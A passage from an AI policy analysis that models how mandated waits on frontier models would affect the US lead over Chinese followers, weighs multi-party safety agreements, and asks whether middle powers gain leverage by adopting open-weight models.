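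The delay is therefore shorter than the wait. If the new model would make research m times as fast, a wait of W days sets the company back by

**W × (1 − 1/m)**

At m = 2, a 60-day wait sets work back 30 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 45. The most it could be set back is the full 60 or 90 days, if the new model were so good that work done without it hardly counted.

Now let followers start 120 days behind, about four months. If they slow down by a share f of the leader's delay D, because they learn from its releases, then after n waits they trail by

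**120 − n × D × (1 − f)**

The table uses the upper limit for D:

| Followers | Lag after one wait (60 / 90 days) | Lag after two waits (60 / 90 days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue at full speed (f = 0) | 60 / 30 days | 0 days / followers lead by 60 |
| Slow by half as much (f = 0.5) | 90 / 75 days | 60 / 30 days |
| Slow by as much as the leader (f = 1) | 120 / 120 days | 120 / 120 days |

With followers at full speed, the United States would still lead after one wait but would lose its whole lead by the second. If m is 2, the middle row applies to full-speed followers instead, and some lead would remain after two waits. Leaders may also have more than 120 days, because they have models before they release them. Two extra months would allow a third 60-day wait before followers caught up.

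The evidence favours an outcome between the first and last rows. Anthropic says Chinese companies are close to the frontier because of talent, gaps in export controls and distillation. Of these, only distillation depends on American releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 slipped partly because distillation had become harder, but the company had used more reinforcement learning to make GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, without a new base model. The first row is least believable where it puts followers ahead, since they would run out of things to copy and would still have far less computing power.

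The rule also has a gap, because a company could sell its new model during the wait, and a follower could use that model to write code and run experiments while its developer is barred from doing so. To close the gap, the law would have to restrict customers' use of the model for AI research or delay its sale. Delaying the sale would also keep the model from distillers, which moves followers towards the last row, but the developer would lose revenue.

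All this makes a unilateral slowdown harder to defend in Washington. In his interview, Leicht argued that even an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, because US strategy depends on leading at the frontier, while China is catching up in chips and in putting AI to use. He preferred a narrower ban on closed loops in which AI improves itself with little human involvement.

### Agreements with more parties

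Because followers are four months behind the leaders, an agreement on the most capable models must include several Chinese companies as well as a few American ones. It must also include anyone who can afford to train published weights further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. If no one could follow the leaders, an agreement among the American companies would be enough.

More parties mean more chances of a breach. If each party had an independent 95% chance of keeping its promise, all of them would do so 77% of the time with five parties and 36% of the time with 20. (The probabilities are invented, and one breach would probably provoke others.)

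An agreement could involve fewer parties if it limited large training runs, because few organisations have the hardware for them. China's draft export catalogue and the Biden administration's rule share a threshold, which suggests that the two governments could at least agree on a definition. But such a limit would not cover modifications to a capable model that take little computing power, and the amount of computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling.

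Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that American export controls can buy time but no longer determine who leads in AI. If someone uses that time, it may be all that a safety agreement needs.

### Whether adopting states can use these channels on purpose

A ministry that moves from Claude to Qwen takes a little revenue from Anthropic. If a whole country that spent $500 million a year on Claude switched, Anthropic would lose about 1% of its estimated sales. Even a larger loss would not signal to the company that it should test its models more carefully. Anthropic might instead cut prices or release its next model sooner. The switch would also help open-weight developers, so the leaders would lose slightly more by slowing down, which is the opposite of what a government worried about catastrophic risk would want.

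Adopting open-weight models also does not give a state a place in negotiations. Negotiators need the states that host large computing clusters or make the equipment for them, and a country that downloads weights may do neither. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball write that middle powers "do not control whether and how AI gets built".

Middle powers have more promising sources of leverage, but they don't come from using open models. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht considers pressure through the chip supply chain, most obviously through ASML, and regulation that reduces AI companies' sales. Forethought suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying shares in frontier companies, and using their models so widely that cutting the country off would be expensive. That last option requires being a good customer of the closed developers. Shares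 would give a country influence over safety decisions only if they carried enough votes.

The June episode shows that a developer's home government can do much more than other governments. Within 18 days of issuing its order, the US government had obtained a new safeguard on Fable 5 and promises of earlier testing. Britain had contributed expert testers, who probably influenced the safeguards before release, but it could not keep its own access.

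Open weights could still help an adopting state indirectly, by making its threats believable. A government might refuse to buy any model whose developer does not allow outside safety tests. If its hospitals depend on that model, the developer can expect the government to give way. If the hospitals can run on an open model at a tolerable loss, the government can hold out, and the developer has to weigh the cost of the tests against the lost sales. One small country would rarely change the developer's decision, but a group of large buyers might. They would have to ask for safety measures specifically, and in June most of them were asking for access.
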